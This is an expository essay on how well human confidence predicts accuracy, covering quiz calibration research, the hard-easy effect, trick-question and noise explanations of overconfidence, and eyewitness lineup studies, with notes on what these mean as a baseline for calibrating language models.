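# How well human confidence predicts accuracy, and what that implies for language models

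## What it means for confidence to predict accuracy

People usually show how sure they are of a claim, for example by putting a number on it, choosing between "definitely" and "I think", or answering at once instead of hesitating. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how well such signals predict whether the speaker is right, a link they call the confidence–accuracy relationship. They have studied it in people answering quiz questions and in witnesses picking a face from a set of photographs. The same question now applies to language models, because the wording of their answers also varies in how confident it sounds.

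Suppose someone asks a friend and a chatbot when a city's last tram ran, and both reply, "It was definitely 1962." The listener has no timetable to check and wants to know how often people who sound that sure are right. If that rate is known, we can compare the chatbot with it, and ask whether a model that sounds that sure should be right as often as such a person, or more often.

### Felt and expressed confidence

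Expressed confidence is how sure a speaker says or shows they are, and felt confidence is how sure they privately are. Either can be higher than the other. A salesman may express certainty he doesn't feel, and a shy student may mumble an answer she knows is right.

People are often more accurate when they are more confident. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) describe an experiment by the psychologist Stephenson that compared each person's more confident answers with the same person's less confident ones. The correlation between confidence and correctness averaged 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They doubted that eyewitnesses would do as well, since the thought "I was there, so I should know" may lead a witness to overstate their confidence. Sincere witnesses can also be wrong. According to Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence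 and Identification Accuracy*, most of the witnesses who helped to convict people later cleared by DNA tests had spoken in good faith.

Language models have no agreed counterpart to felt confidence. The nearest candidate is the probability a model computes for each possible next piece of text (a "token") as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can compare the probability of the token "C" with the confidence the model states as a number. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated confidence, and the stated confidence matched the models' accuracy about as well as the token probabilities did, or slightly better. The researchers note that the comparison is shaky because they prompted the models to reason in writing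 before answering. Once that reasoning has named option C, the token "C" is almost certain to get a high probability.

Researchers use "faithful expression" for wording whose strength matches the model's internal uncertainty. Such wording can still mislead. If a model's internal probability is 95 percent on questions it answers correctly 60 percent of the time, "definitely" is a faithful word, but a listener who relies on it will be wrong four times in ten. The listener has only the expression to go on, so the main comparison has to be between expression and fact. For written text, this means comparing accuracy with assertiveness, which is how strongly the wording presents a claim as true.

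### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. For example, a perfectly calibrated speaker is right on 80 percent of the claims they make with 80 percent confidence. Measuring calibration requires a scale from 0 to 100. If a friend says "definitely", we can't tell how well calibrated they are without first deciding what percentage the word stands for. We can still count how many of the claims they called definite were true, and this works for any scale that runs from less sure to more sure.

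Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, when the difference is positive. Someone who averages 90 percent confidence and gets 75 percent right is overconfident by 15 points. Because it is a difference between two averages, errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error prevents this. The analyst sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

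expected calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is on average. One measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. If a speaker's confidence is unrelated to accuracy, this probability is 50 percent.

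These properties vary independently, as the five invented speakers below illustrate. Each answers 100 questions and gets exactly 75 right.

| Speaker | Confidence stated, and result | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Correlation of confidence with correctness | Right answer outranks wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% on all 100 (75 right) | 0 | 0 | undefined | 50% |
| Ben | 70% on 50 (35 right), 80% on 50 (40 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 57% |
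| Cleo | 50% on 50 (25 right), 100% on 50 (50 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 83% |
| Dan | 60% on 50 (40 right), 90% on 50 (35 right) | 0 | 20 points | −0.12 | 43% |
| Eve | 95% on 75 (all right), 85% on 25 (all wrong) | 17.5 points | 25 points | 1.00 | 100% |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help a listener tell which of her answers to trust. Dan shows no overconfidence because his two errors cancel, even though he is right more often when he is less sure. Eve is always more confident in her true answers than in her false ones, yet all the answers she rates at 85 percent are false. A listener who knew Eve's habits could use her confidence to pick out every true answer, but one who took her numbers at face value would trust false ones.

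Michael and colleagues report the two calibration measures for eleven models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Average stated confidence was 88 percent and accuracy was 79 percent, so the models were overconfident by 9 points.

All of these figures require many answers. *Russian Norms for 500 General-Knowledge Questions* gives 200 answers at each confidence level as the recommended number for a reliable calibration curve. A careful quiz study can collect that many, but doing so is hard when each witness makes only one identification.

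### Base rates

The base rate is the share of all claims that are true, regardless of the confidence expressed. Suppose a speaker says "definitely" about 60 percent of her true claims and 10 percent of her false ones. The word is diagnostic, meaning that hearing it changes the probability that the claim is true, but how much a listener should trust it also depends on the base rate. If half of her claims are true, then out of 100 claims she says "definitely" about 30 true ones and 5 false ones, so 86 percent of her "definitely" claims are true. If only a fifth of her claims are true, the counts are 12 and 8, and the share falls to 60 percent.

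Wixted and Wells work through the case of the police lineup, in which a witness looks at photographs of one suspect and several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. Suppose 1,000 witnesses choose at random from six-person lineups that contain the culprit, and another 1,000 choose at random from lineups in which an innocent suspect has replaced the culprit. About 167 witnesses in each group will pick the suspect, so half of the identified suspects will be guilty even though no witness remembered anything. The figure is 50 percent because half the lineups contain the culprit, and it would be lower if fewer did. Likewise, if a language model gets 90 percent of school geography questions right overall, and the answers it labels "definitely" are also right 90 percent of the time, the label doesn't help identify which answers are right.

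### Perfect calibration with a low correlation

For years psychologists measured how well confidence predicts accuracy by the correlation between the two, coding a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In early eyewitness experiments the correlation was between 0 and about 0.2. Many readers, including American courts, concluded that a witness's confidence means little, and a long dispute followed.

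Juslin, Olsson and Winman objected in 1996 that the correlation cannot support that conclusion. As Wixted and Wells retell the argument, the correlation can be low even when calibration is perfect, meaning that confidence matches accuracy exactly. In the table, Ben and Cleo are both perfectly calibrated and both get 75 answers right, but Ben's correlation is 0.12 and Cleo's is 0.58.

The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Write c for the confidence stated in an answer, and y for its correctness, 1 or 0. The covariance of the two is the average of c × y minus the product of their averages. Under perfect calibration, the answers given at confidence c have an average correctness of exactly c. The average of c × y is then the average of c², and the average of y equals the average of c. The covariance reduces to the average of c² minus the square of the average of c, which is the variance of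 confidence. Dividing by the two standard deviations, as the definition of a correlation requires, leaves

correlation = standard deviation of confidence ÷ standard deviation of correctness

With 75 percent of answers right, the standard deviation of correctness is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433. Ben's confidence is 5 points above or below its average, so his correlation is 0.05 ÷ 0.433, or 0.12. Cleo's is 25 points above or below, which gives 0.58. For a perfectly calibrated speaker with a given accuracy, then, the correlation depends only on how much their confidence varies. It reaches 1 only if every answer comes with either 0 or 100 percent confidence. A perfectly calibrated person who answered two-choice questions with confidence spread evenly from 50 to 100 percent would have a correlation of 0.33, which readers used to other uses of the statistic would call modest.

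Real data show the same pattern. The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), a US review of eyewitness research, reconstructs Juslin's results from his published plots. Witnesses who were about 15, 35, 55, 75 and 95 percent confident were right 23, 51, 53, 76 and 89 percent of the time, respectively. Across all 275 trials, confidence averaged 66 percent and accuracy 67 percent, with an expected calibration error of about 6 points. Most people would call these witnesses well calibrated. Yet the correlation between confidence and accuracy is only about 0.43 across individual trials. It is 0.98 across the five group averages, because averaging removes the luck of single answers, so reporting only one of these figures can make the same witnesses look poor or superb. The groups are also small, which makes their accuracy figures uncertain. The lowest-confidence group has 25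 trials and a standard error of 8.5 points.

Olsson and Juslin (2002), in *Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses*, pooled a set of studies and found that the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only weakly related to the calibration score.

The correlation is still useful despite this. Ben's 0.12 is low because his confidence hardly distinguishes his right answers from his wrong ones, as the last column of the table also shows. The correlation roughly measures discrimination, but people misread it as a measure of trustworthiness. Wixted and Wells add that it suits comparing how confident people are, on average, when they are right and when they are wrong, which is not the question a listener has. A juror, or a person reading a chatbot's reply, knows the confidence and wants to know the chance of being right.

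### What a human baseline is

A baseline is a score used to judge another score. Calling a model "as well calibrated as people" compares its result with a human result on the same measure. There is no single human result for this comparison, although the phrase suggests there is.

How well confidence predicts accuracy depends on the task. Olsson and Juslin found that witnesses who identified a face could be reasonably well calibrated, while those who identified a voice in similar circumstances were less accurate and overconfident, even when the task was easy. Within a single kind of task, people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and much less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones (the hard-easy effect). Researchers can therefore get very different human baselines depending on which questions they choose.

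Individuals also varied widely around Stephenson's average of 0.48. The link between confidence and accuracy can depend on what the speaker decided. In *Eyewitness identification performance is not affected by time-of-day optimality*, confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.36 among witnesses who picked someone from a lineup, but the correlation was not significant among those who said the culprit was absent. A baseline drawn from people making positive claims is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust a confident "no".

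A witness's reported confidence in an identification also depends on whether it is recorded before or after someone comments on the choice. Wixted and Wells cite a meta-analysis in which a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raised witnesses' confidence in mistaken identifications by about a full standard deviation. Confidence in correct identifications rose less, so the remark also made confidence less useful for telling correct identifications from mistaken ones. Witnesses in these experiments were asked how sure they had been before the remark, and they misremembered.

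The measured link between confidence and accuracy can also depend on which errors the analyst counts. Wixted and Wells construct an example of 30 witnesses who each pick someone from a lineup and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. If every wrong pick counts as an error, witnesses who give a 5 are right 80 percent of the time and those who give a 1 are right 33 percent of the time. But courts never try fillers, the lineup members police already know are innocent. If the analyst excludes filler picks, the figures rise to 100 percent and 50 percent. Both calculations are correct, with the first describing the witnesses' memory and the second describing the risk to a suspect.

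Tests of models involve the same choice, though less visibly. Michael and colleagues dropped answers they could not parse and 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", and kept only the questions for which every model had given a usable answer. This reduced their set of logic problems from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, from 230 questions to 86. Anyone who wanted a human baseline for comparison would have to decide how to treat the other 144 questions and any people who answered "maybe".

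## Quiz experiments and the theories built on them

The choice of questions is also central to a long dispute over the best-known human baseline, the finding that people are overconfident about what they know. Most of the evidence comes from quizzes in which participants answer general-knowledge questions with two options each, such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Hyderabad or Islamabad?" For each question, they pick an answer and write down the chance that it is right, from 50 percent for a pure guess to 100 percent for certainty.

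### The early results

In the first wave of these studies, people were typically right on about 60 percent of the answers they gave with 70 percent confidence, and on about 75 percent of those they gave with 90 percent confidence (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980).

In 1977, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied the answers people felt surest of, using several kinds of question and several ways of stating confidence, including odds. Koriat and colleagues report that in this study, answers people called absolutely certain were wrong about 20 percent of the time, and that participants trusted their certainty enough to risk money on it. Someone who is right four times in five breaks even at odds of 4 to 1. If she offers 100 to 1, staking $100 to win $1, she can expect to win $80 and lose $2,000 over 100 bets.

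In the same year, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked whether people who know more also know more about how much they know. Their participants averaged 72 percent confidence and got 64 percent right, but the gap depended on difficulty. According to *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), people were overconfident on questions that fewer than about 75 percent of them answered correctly, and underconfident on easier ones. Michael and colleagues have since found this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in language models.

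*Calibration of probabilities*, a 1982 chapter by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, reviews the research up to 1980. It treats a probability as a degree of belief, with no correct value in the world to compare it with. On that view, nobody can show that a single "70 percent" was mistaken, though a hundred of them can be shown to be poorly calibrated. By then the field's two robust findings were overconfidence and its dependence on difficulty. Plous (1993), in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, lists some professionals who get regular feedback, such as weather forecasters, among the people who show little or no overconfidence.

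### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

In 2008, Moore and Healy separated three meanings of "overconfidence". In Michael and colleagues' summary, overestimation is thinking you are better than you are, overplacement is an exaggerated belief that you are better than others, and overprecision is excessive certainty that you know the truth. A quiz-taker who thinks she got 8 out of 10 when she got 6 is overestimating. If she wrongly thinks she beat most of the class, she is overplacing.

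A person can show one of these without the others. Michael and colleagues give the example of a student who is convinced she failed an exam that she passed. She underestimates her score but is overprecise, because she is too sure of her low estimate.

Difficulty can push estimation and placement in opposite directions. Moore and Small found in 2007 that people underestimate their scores on easy tests but think they did better than others, while on hard tests they overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others. One possible reason is that people know less about others' performance than about their own, so their guesses about others stay closer to the middle of the scale. Suppose everyone scores 9 out of 10. A participant might guess 8 for herself and 7 for everyone else, underestimating her own score but still placing herself above the others. If everyone scores 2, she might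 guess 3 for herself and 4 for everyone else.

The standard quiz measure can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that an answer is right is the same as overestimating its chance of being right. To separate them, an experimenter must also ask for something else, such as the person's estimate of their total score and how certain they are of it.

### Why interval estimates look worse

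Some experimenters ask for a range instead of a choice. A participant might have to give a range of years that she is 90 percent sure includes the invention of the zipper. If she is well calibrated, 90 percent of her ranges will contain the right answer over many questions. In practice, fewer do, and the overconfidence is larger than with two-choice questions.

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and adjust too little in either direction. Juslin and colleagues report that anchoring played only a modest role in later experiments. Most of the difference between the formats came from how random variation in people's judgments interacts with the question format.

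A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that if a judge were perfectly consistent, the errors in her best guesses about dates would follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 years. A range of 16.5 years on each side of her guess would then contain the true date 90 percent of the time. Now suppose she is a little inconsistent, so that on any given day the whole range is 10 years earlier or 10 years later than it would otherwise be, equally often. She has no overall tendency to guess early or late, and her ranges are as wide as before. Yet they contain the true date only 74 percent of the time, because each shift moves the range away from the dates most likely to be true.

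The same inconsistency does much less harm on a two-choice question. If her answers are right 75 percent of the time and her stated confidence varies between 65 and 85 percent but averages 75, her measured overconfidence is zero. Random errors cancel out when an analyst averages confidence, but errors in either direction make a range miss more often. A model's 90 percent ranges and people's confidence in single answers are therefore results from two different tests.

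### Biased reasoning or noise

Koriat and colleagues proposed that people are overconfident because they first choose an answer and then search memory for evidence, mostly retrieving evidence that favours their choice. The search is also short. Participants told to write down every reason they could find for and against each answer produced about three on average.

In 1994 Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed that a judge without any such bias can look overconfident. Confidence and accuracy are only imperfectly related, so if we group answers by one of them, the average of the other will be less extreme (statisticians call this regression to the mean). For example, an invented judge, Fay, answers 100 hard questions and gets 60 right, then answers 100 easy ones and gets 90 right. The questions are mixed together and nobody tells her which are which, but her sense of whether a question is hard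 or easy is correct 80 percent of the time.

Of the 100 questions that feel easy to Fay, 80 are easy and 20 are hard, so she gets 72 + 12 = 84 right. Of the 100 that feel hard, she gets 48 + 18 = 66 right. She has learned these rates from experience, so she states 84 percent confidence when a question feels easy and 66 percent when it feels hard.

| Fay's questions | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
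|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that feel hard | 66% | 66% | 0 |
| 100 that feel easy | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| 100 that are hard | 69.6% | 60% | +9.6 points |
| 100 that are easy | 80.4% | 90% | −9.6 points |
| All 200 | 75% | 75% | 0 |

Fay is perfectly calibrated and could not do better given what she can feel. But an experimenter who puts the hard questions in one quiz and the easy ones in another will find the hard-easy effect. Her confidence falls by less than her accuracy from the easy quiz to the hard one because 20 of the hard questions feel easy to her.

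Noise in reporting produces a related illusion. Suppose another judge, Gus, knows that half of his answers have a 70 percent chance of being right and half have an 80 percent chance, but he writes down a number that is randomly 10 points too high or too low. His 90s are all answers with an 80 percent chance, so he gets 80 percent of them right. His 60s are all answers with a 70 percent chance, so he gets 70 percent of them right. He looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, although his average confidence and his accuracy are both 75 percent. A result such as "90 percent sure, 75 percent right" is therefore weak evidence of biased thinking unless we also know the averages.

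Juslin and colleagues describe two more ways in which the hard-easy effect can arise without biased thinking. One comes from the limits of the confidence scale, which runs from 50 to 100 percent. If a set of questions is so hard that people do no better than guessing, their average confidence can't fall below their accuracy, so any reporting error shows up as overconfidence. If they get every question right, any error shows up as underconfidence.

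The other comes from how the overconfidence score is calculated. The score is confidence minus accuracy, so bad luck that lowers a person's measured accuracy raises their measured overconfidence by the same amount. Juslin and colleagues illustrate this with four cases in which confidence and long-run accuracy are both 75 percent. Chance makes the observed accuracy 80, 70, 80 and 70 percent. The low scorers look overconfident by 5 points and the high scorers underconfident by 5, and the correlation between accuracy and overconfidence is −1.

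They then corrected for both problems in 17 data sets from their own laboratory at Uppsala. To remove the arithmetical link, they used a method from Klayman and colleagues that measures difficulty on half the questions and overconfidence on the other half. Before correction, question sets with 10 points lower accuracy had about 6 points more overconfidence. Correcting for either problem alone reduced this to about 4 points, and correcting for both reduced it to 2, which they could not distinguish from zero.

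This is a large reduction, but I would not say that the effect vanished. With so few data sets, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a slight reversal of the effect to almost 5 points, and Juslin and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when one correction is applied on top of another. Klayman and colleagues also found no significant hard-easy effect across eight topics after their correction, which makes the result more credible.

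Ferrell, a systems engineer at the University of Arizona, offers a rival signal-detection model. In his model, people sense how strongly the evidence favours an answer and use cutoffs to turn that feeling into a number, so that anything above a certain strength becomes "90 percent". When the questions get harder, people fail to move the cutoffs, so they still say "90 percent" for the same strength of feeling even though more of those answers are wrong. Juslin and colleagues argue that their corrections remove the main support for this model, because little of the hard-easy effect is left for it to explain.

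### Trick questions

Noise can explain why overconfidence rises with difficulty, but it can't by itself explain why average confidence was higher than average accuracy in so many quizzes. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that the experimenters had caused the gap by picking misleading questions.

In their theory, a person who doesn't remember the answer looks for a cue that has worked before. Asked which of two German cities is larger, someone might recall that only one has a football team in the top division, the Bundesliga. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with the team was larger in 91 percent of the pairs where only one city had a team. Someone who has learned this pattern will choose the city with the team and be about 91 percent confident. That confidence will be well calibrated as long as the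 questions are a fair sample of city pairs.

Quiz writers don't usually choose a representative sample of questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare them to a wine lover who asks a friend to guess where a bottle comes from, and sometimes picks an untypical one to test him. The friend's knowledge of wine is sound, but he guesses wrong more often than he would with ordinary bottles. Similarly, a quiz is more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north than to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. Rome is farther north than New York, but almost everyone gets this wrong.

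To test this, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz about all 300 pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. On the general-knowledge questions, their confidence averaged 66.7 percent and they got 52.9 percent right, so they were overconfident by about 14 points. On the city pairs, confidence averaged 70.8 percent and accuracy 71.7 percent. When students said they were 100 percent sure, they were right 72 percent of the time on the general-knowledge questions and 91 percent on the city pairs.

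The subject matter of the city questions is an unlikely cause. Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, and the students were overconfident on those too. This doesn't decide between trick questions and noise as the explanation, since choosing city pairs because many students missed them is much like putting Fay's hard questions in a separate quiz.

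Griffin and Tversky also objected in 1992 that the random city questions were easier than the general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain why the overconfidence disappeared. When they asked about randomly chosen American states, on topics where people got only 49 to 68 percent right, they found overconfidence again.

By 1998, researchers had run enough two-choice quizzes for Juslin and colleagues to compare 130 samples of questions. They classed a sample as representative only if the original researchers had defined a population, such as all the countries in the world, and drawn from it at random.

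| | Selected questions (95 samples) | Representative questions (35 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Average accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

People were equally confident about the selected and the representative questions, but they got more of the selected ones wrong. Gigerenzer's theory predicts this if people's confidence follows cues that work in ordinary life. To address Griffin and Tversky's objection, Juslin and colleagues also compared only hard samples, with an accuracy of 65 percent in both groups. Overconfidence was 10 points for the selected questions and 5 points for the representative ones. So the way the questions were chosen affected overconfidence even when difficulty was equal, though half the overconfidence remained on hard representative questions.

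The remaining overconfidence could come from noise, as with Fay, or from a genuine bias. Juslin and colleagues proposed that a genuine bias should appear at most levels of difficulty, including on easy questions, where noise works against it. They found no study with representative questions and accuracy above 75 percent that showed significant overconfidence. They also asked how Koriat's one-sided search for evidence could explain why people are underconfident on easy questions. Presumably people would have to search for reasons against their own answers, which is hard to believe.

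Other researchers disagreed, including Keren, who concluded in 1997 that there was enough evidence to dismiss the idea that overconfidence is entirely a statistical artifact. Juslin and colleagues limited their own conclusion to two-choice general-knowledge questions, and accepted that people may well be biased about their own abilities or prospects. When Gigerenzer and colleagues repeated the Konstanz experiment with 97 new students, the result was less clear-cut. Overconfidence on the random city pairs was 2 points with one version of the confidence scale and almost 4 with the other, compared with 14 to 16 on the selected questions.

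I think the evidence shows that much of the famous overconfidence came from how researchers wrote and sorted their questions. For two-choice general knowledge questions, a fair human baseline is a gap of a few percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Gaps of 10 or 15 points occur when the questions are unusually misleading.

### Knowledge people don't know they lack

Moore, one of the researchers behind the study of eleven language models, still regards overprecision as real, and in 2023 he described it as a property of thinking systems in general. Michael and colleagues give the core of the argument, which is that a fallible agent will sometimes be wrong because it lacks relevant facts, including some it doesn't know it is missing. A person can lower her confidence when a doubt occurs to her, but she can't directly adjust it for a fact she has never heard of.

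This fits the finding, cited by Michael and colleagues, that people become less overconfident when prompted to consider what information they lack. It may also help explain why people can be well calibrated on random city pairs. The 91 percent for the football cue already includes the cases where some unknown fact made the smaller city the one with the team, so someone who has learned how often the cue works can be well calibrated without knowing why it fails. If Moore is right, overprecision should be worst where people have no such record, as with one-off predictions or unfamiliar subjects. The quiz data above can't be used to test this, because nearly all of them come from ordinary general knowledge questions.

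### Confidence and the popular answer

If people rely on the same cues, they will also tend to make the same mistakes. Koriat later found that people are more confident when they choose the popular answer, whether or not it is right. The popular answer is correct on most quiz questions, so confident people are right more often, but this relationship reverses on questions that mislead the majority.

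Suppose 100 people say whether New York or Rome is farther north. Eighty choose New York, with an average confidence of 80 percent, and twenty choose Rome, with an average of 65 percent. Rome is farther north, so the more confident group is wrong, and a listener who went by confidence would do worse than one who flipped a coin. If the question were about Berlin and Rome, the confident majority would be right. A quiz with 90 questions like the Berlin one and 10 like the New York one would still produce a reasonably strong overall correlation between confidence and accuracy.

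A good discrimination score on a typical quiz doesn't mean that people can detect their own errors on each question. Part of it comes from the popular answer usually being right, so the score will be lower on a set with more misleading questions. For the same reason, agreement among several confident people is weaker evidence than it seems if they all relied on the same cue.

### Words instead of numbers

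People rarely attach percentages to what they say, so quizzes that require them may make people's judgment look worse than it is. The psychologist Zimmer argued in the 1980s that people judge more realistically, and with less overconfidence, when they use phrases such as "very likely" instead of numerical probabilities. Gigerenzer and colleagues mention his work as a largely unexplored alternative to their own.

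Some evidence goes against the idea. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, tried a procedure that played down the need to produce numbers and made people compare how well they knew the answers to different questions. Apart from some small pockets of improvement, the results were indistinguishable from those of ordinary quizzes.

In 1993, Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed in numbers. Each participant chose a few probability phrases and said what each meant as a number, so the experimenters could score words and percentages in the same way. Overall accuracy scores were nearly identical in the two formats, though people were somewhat more overconfident when they used words. This suggests that words predict accuracy about as well as numbers do, provided we know what each speaker means by each phrase.

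People attach different probabilities to the same phrase, and listeners usually don't know which one a speaker means. Suppose a speaker uses "likely" to mean 70 percent, and 70 percent of the claims she calls likely turn out to be true. She is perfectly calibrated, but a listener who takes "likely" to mean 85 percent will trust her too much, and one who takes it to mean 55 percent will trust her too little. Anyone who scores the calibration of words therefore has to choose between the speaker's meaning and the listener's, because the same sentence can be well calibrated under one and badly calibrated under the other.

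Numbers have a milder version of this problem. After the quiz, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked the Konstanz students what share of their answers at each confidence level had been correct. For the answers they had marked 100 percent, the students estimated 93 percent, and the true figure was 89 percent. They evidently didn't think that "100 percent sure" meant "never wrong". In the second experiment, the researchers told the students that the share of correct answers at each confidence level should match that level, but this made little difference to the results.

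### What a quiz can and cannot measure

Quizzes are useful because the experimenter knows the right answer to every question and can control how hard the questions are or draw them at random from a defined population. Without those controls, it would have been very difficult to discover that so much of the overconfidence comes from the choice of questions.

The stakes in quiz experiments are low, however. In the first Konstanz experiment, half of the students could win 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance in their group. The prize raised confidence by an average of 3.6 points in the categories above 60 percent, mainly among students who had not been warned about overconfidence, but it did not raise the share of correct answers. A warning alone changed nothing. Perhaps the students took the prize as a reason to sound sure. We can't tell from this how people would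 behave if a wrong answer could get them fired or send someone to prison.

A quiz also forces people to answer every question. In conversation they can stay silent, say "no idea" or change the subject, so listeners hear only the claims people chose to make. In the first Konstanz experiment, students gave a confidence of exactly 50 percent, meaning they were guessing, for 8,178 of the 27,999 answers (29 percent). Most of those guesses would never come up in an ordinary conversation.

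Students would look more overconfident if they spoke only when they felt sure. We can estimate by how much from the figures that Gigerenzer and colleagues report for each confidence level, taking the midpoint of each range. Over all the answers, confidence averaged about 70 percent and accuracy 69 percent, a gap of 1 point. Without the pure guesses, the averages are 79 and 74 percent. For the answers that students were more than 90 percent sure of, they are 99 and 87 percent, a gap of about 12 points.

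## Staged-crime experiments with eyewitnesses

In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists began to test police procedures for eyewitness identification, mostly by staging crimes. Each witness usually makes one decision about one stranger's face, instead of answering dozens of questions. The researchers know whether the decision is right because they cast the "culprit".

### How a mock-crime experiment works

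Participants watch a crime, either on video or acted out live. Wixted and Wells mention a snatched purse, a planted bomb and a robbery at a cash machine. After a delay, which has ranged from minutes to nine months, the experimenter shows each witness a lineup of photographs. Usually, about half of the witnesses see a lineup containing the culprit and five or seven similar-looking fillers. The others see the same lineup, except that the culprit's photograph is replaced with one of a similar-looking person, who represents an innocent suspect.

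The witness either picks a face or says that the culprit isn't there, which researchers call rejecting the lineup. The witness then rates their confidence in that decision. Two of the six possible outcomes are correct.

| Witness's decision | Culprit in the lineup | Culprit not in the lineup |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the suspect | Correct | Wrong, and an innocent person is in danger |
| Picks a filler | Wrong, and the police know it | Wrong, and the police know it |
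| Rejects the lineup | Wrong | Correct |

Many experiments don't designate an innocent suspect. To estimate how often witnesses would pick one, researchers divide the total number of picks from lineups without the culprit by the number of faces in each lineup. This assumes that an innocent suspect attracts no more picks than anyone else in the lineup.

### How the verdict changed with the measure

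The early correlations, between 0 and about 0.2, pooled all the witnesses, including those who rejected the lineup. Sporer, Penrod and colleagues (1995), in *Choosing, Confidence, and Accuracy*, separated the witnesses who picked someone from those who didn't. Across 30 experiments, the correlation was 0.41 among those who picked someone and clearly weaker among the rest. The separation makes sense for courts, because only a witness who has picked someone will testify against that person. Wixted and Wells point out that later papers often cite this result as evidence that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, although the 1995 paper's point was that confidence is a better guide than people had thought.

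Early correlations may also have been low because all the witnesses in an experiment saw the same event in the same conditions. If everyone had a similar view of the thief, their memories will be similarly good and they will be similarly confident. As the algebra in the first section shows, even a well-calibrated group has a low correlation if its members' confidence hardly varies. *Accuracy and Confidence in Person Identification* found a strong relationship between confidence and accuracy when witnessing conditions varied widely.

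Researchers later drew calibration curves, which group witnesses by stated confidence and show what share of each group was right. Brewer and Wells published an influential example in 2006, using a video of a thief and a waiter. Among witnesses who picked someone from a lineup, those who were 0 to 20 percent confident were right 26.6 percent of the time, and those who were 90 to 100 percent confident were right 84.9 percent of the time. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.32 for the thief and 0.36 for the waiter, even though the most confident witnesses were right about three times as often as the least confident.

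Wixted and Wells argue that even this curve doesn't measure what a jury needs to know, because it counts filler picks as errors and those picks never lead to a trial. They prefer suspect-identification accuracy, which is the number of guilty suspects picked at a given level of confidence divided by the number of all suspects picked at that level.

A reanalysis of the original data from three of the 30 older experiments found an average correlation of 0.37 between confidence and accuracy. But 61 percent of the suspects witnesses picked with the lowest confidence were guilty, compared with 97 percent of those they picked with the highest.

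They then collected 20 newer studies, 15 of which used a scale from 0 to 100. On average, 63.7 percent of the suspects picked with 0 to 20 percent confidence were guilty, compared with 97.1 percent of those picked with 90 to 100 percent confidence. Across studies, the low-confidence figure ranged from 37.5 to 83.3 percent and the high-confidence figure from 94.2 to 99.7 percent. Half the lineups contained the culprit, so random picking would give 50 percent, and the low-confidence picks were only modestly better than that.

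These are the best results the method has produced, and they come from selected conditions. All the witnesses were adults, the lineups were designed to be fair, and the witnesses rated their confidence within five minutes of choosing. In most of the studies, the number of innocent suspects picked was estimated from the lineup size. The 15 studies are not fully independent, because one reuses some witnesses from Brewer and Wells's experiment.

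### From 85 percent to 97 percent

The 84.9 percent from Brewer and Wells and the 97.1 percent from the pooled studies describe much the same performance, because the second figure leaves out witnesses who picked fillers. Suppose 100 witnesses pick someone with high confidence. Of these, 85 pick the culprit, and the other 15 pick someone from a lineup without the culprit. If that lineup is fair and has six faces, about one in six of the mistaken picks, or 2.5, falls on the innocent suspect. The other 12.5 fall on fillers, and the police discard them. That leaves 87.5 picks of a suspect, of which 85, or 97.1 percent, are correct.

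Wixted and Wells use this reasoning to convert published calibration curves. The odds are the share of picks that are right divided by the share that are wrong, and

suspect-identification accuracy = odds ÷ (odds + 1 ÷ lineup size)

For 84.9 percent, the odds are 0.849 ÷ 0.151, or 5.62. Lineups in these experiments usually have six or eight faces, and the choice of size makes little difference at high confidence.

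| Brewer and Wells's witnesses | Share of picks that are right | Suspects guilty, six faces | Suspects guilty, eight faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% confident | 26.6% | 68.5% | 74.4% |
| 90–100% confident | 84.9% | 97.1% | 97.8% |

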